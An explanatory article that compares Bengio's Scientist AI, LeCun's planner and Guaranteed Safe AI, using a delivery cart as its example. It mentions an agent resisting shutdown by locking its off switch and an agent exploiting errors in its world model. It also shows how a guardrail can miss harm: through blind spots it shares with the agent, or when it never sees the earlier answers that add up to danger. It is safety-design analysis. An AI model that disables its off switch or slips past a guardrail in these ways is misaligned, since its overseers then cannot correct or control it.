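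How the system combines the two goals matters. Suppose one route gives the cart a 99% chance of delivering the medicine and a 95% chance of avoiding an accident, while a slower route gives 80% and 99.9%. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance of achieving both is about 94% on the first route and 80% on the second. A cart that maximizes this chance would take the first route, even though an accident is 50 times as likely there. It would need a separate limit on accident risk to choose the slower one.

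According to the summary of the interview, the agent and its guardrail would be the same model answering different questions, so neither would have a reason to outwit the other. But they would also share blind spots. Model exploitation would lead the agent to actions whose danger the Predictor underestimates, and the guardrail would underestimate it too. A separately trained guardrail would be more likely to catch the mistake.

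An honest Predictor also doesn't make an agent's goal harmless. It would correctly predict that locking the off switch improves the cart's chance of making a delivery, so giving the scaffold goals to pursue brings back the difficulties of writing a correctable objective.

### Whether it would arrive in time

Scientist AI may also come too late. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million and hoped for hundreds of millions with government support, but training a model at the scale of the leading companies would cost billions. LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It will also fine-tune existing open models to behave more like Scientist AI. Fine-tuning is quicker and could show whether honesty reduces a model's abilities, but it doesn't provide the mathematical guarantee.

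Bengio replies that much of the existing technology would carry over, including the network architectures and most of the training data. He expects Scientist AI to reason better than current models in unfamiliar situations, because it learns causes instead of imitating text. Wiblin doubts this, since companies would presumably invest in the method if it were better. Bengio answers that companies don't yet understand the method and that competition keeps them focused on small improvements to their existing systems. He also argues that, although Scientist AI may fail, the stakes are too high to rely on one approach.

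Commenters on the interview also objected that people may ignore a Scientist AI's answers. In their example, the AI estimates an 88.5% chance that a plan for building superintelligence will end in disaster. A few careful developers stop, but others never ask, and some go ahead because they fear a more reckless group will build it first. Bengio agrees that technical safety is not enough and wants countries to agree on how to develop advanced AI and share its benefits. He told Wiblin he now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control.

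### Asking for a proof

Some researchers want stronger evidence than a Predictor's estimate before an AI system acts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and co-authors including Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes a framework with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and the specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

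For the cart, the world model might set limits on how fast people can walk and how far the wheels can slip. The specification might allow at most one collision in a million trips. LeCun's planner would check the guardrail cost of only the plans it considers, but a verifier would have to show that the cart stays within the collision limit for every movement of people and every wheel slip that the world model allows.

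If a proof of this kind covers every action a cart could take and the world model is right, the cart cannot break the specification, whatever goals it has, including hidden ones. But the proof no longer guarantees this if the model leaves out something important, such as a child who runs faster than the model assumes.

Working examples in 2026 were narrow. JEPA-Shield's mathematical guarantee, for instance, covers only vehicles moving among stationary obstacles. Writing proofs has become much easier now that Claude can help produce one millions of lines long. The harder task is to describe a hospital ward, and everything that counts as harm in it, precisely enough for a proof to be useful.

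### Where each design puts goals, memory and checks

| | LeCun's planner | Scientist AI with a scaffold | Guaranteed Safe AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | In the task objective and the intrinsic cost | In the scaffold, with none in the Predictor | In the AI system, within limits set by the specification |
| Memory | In a separate module that also helps to train the critic | In the scaffold, because the Predictor is stateless | In the AI system, and the proof has to allow for it |
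| Checks | Guardrail cost of each predicted state | Predicted increase in harm from each answer or action | Proof that the system meets the specification |
| Main weakness | The planner exploits errors in the world model | Honest errors, and untested assumptions about training | The world model or the specification leaves something out |

LeCun's planner and an agent built on the Predictor would both search for actions that score well on a written goal, so both could exploit errors in their predictions. The Predictor's advantage is that its training does not reward deliberate errors of this kind.

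Keeping memory in the scaffold makes it as easy to correct as any other external store. But leaving memory out altogether would make the system less safe. The ten answers that together raise the probability of harm to 36% each look acceptable alone, and the guardrail can detect the danger only if the scaffold gives it the earlier answers.
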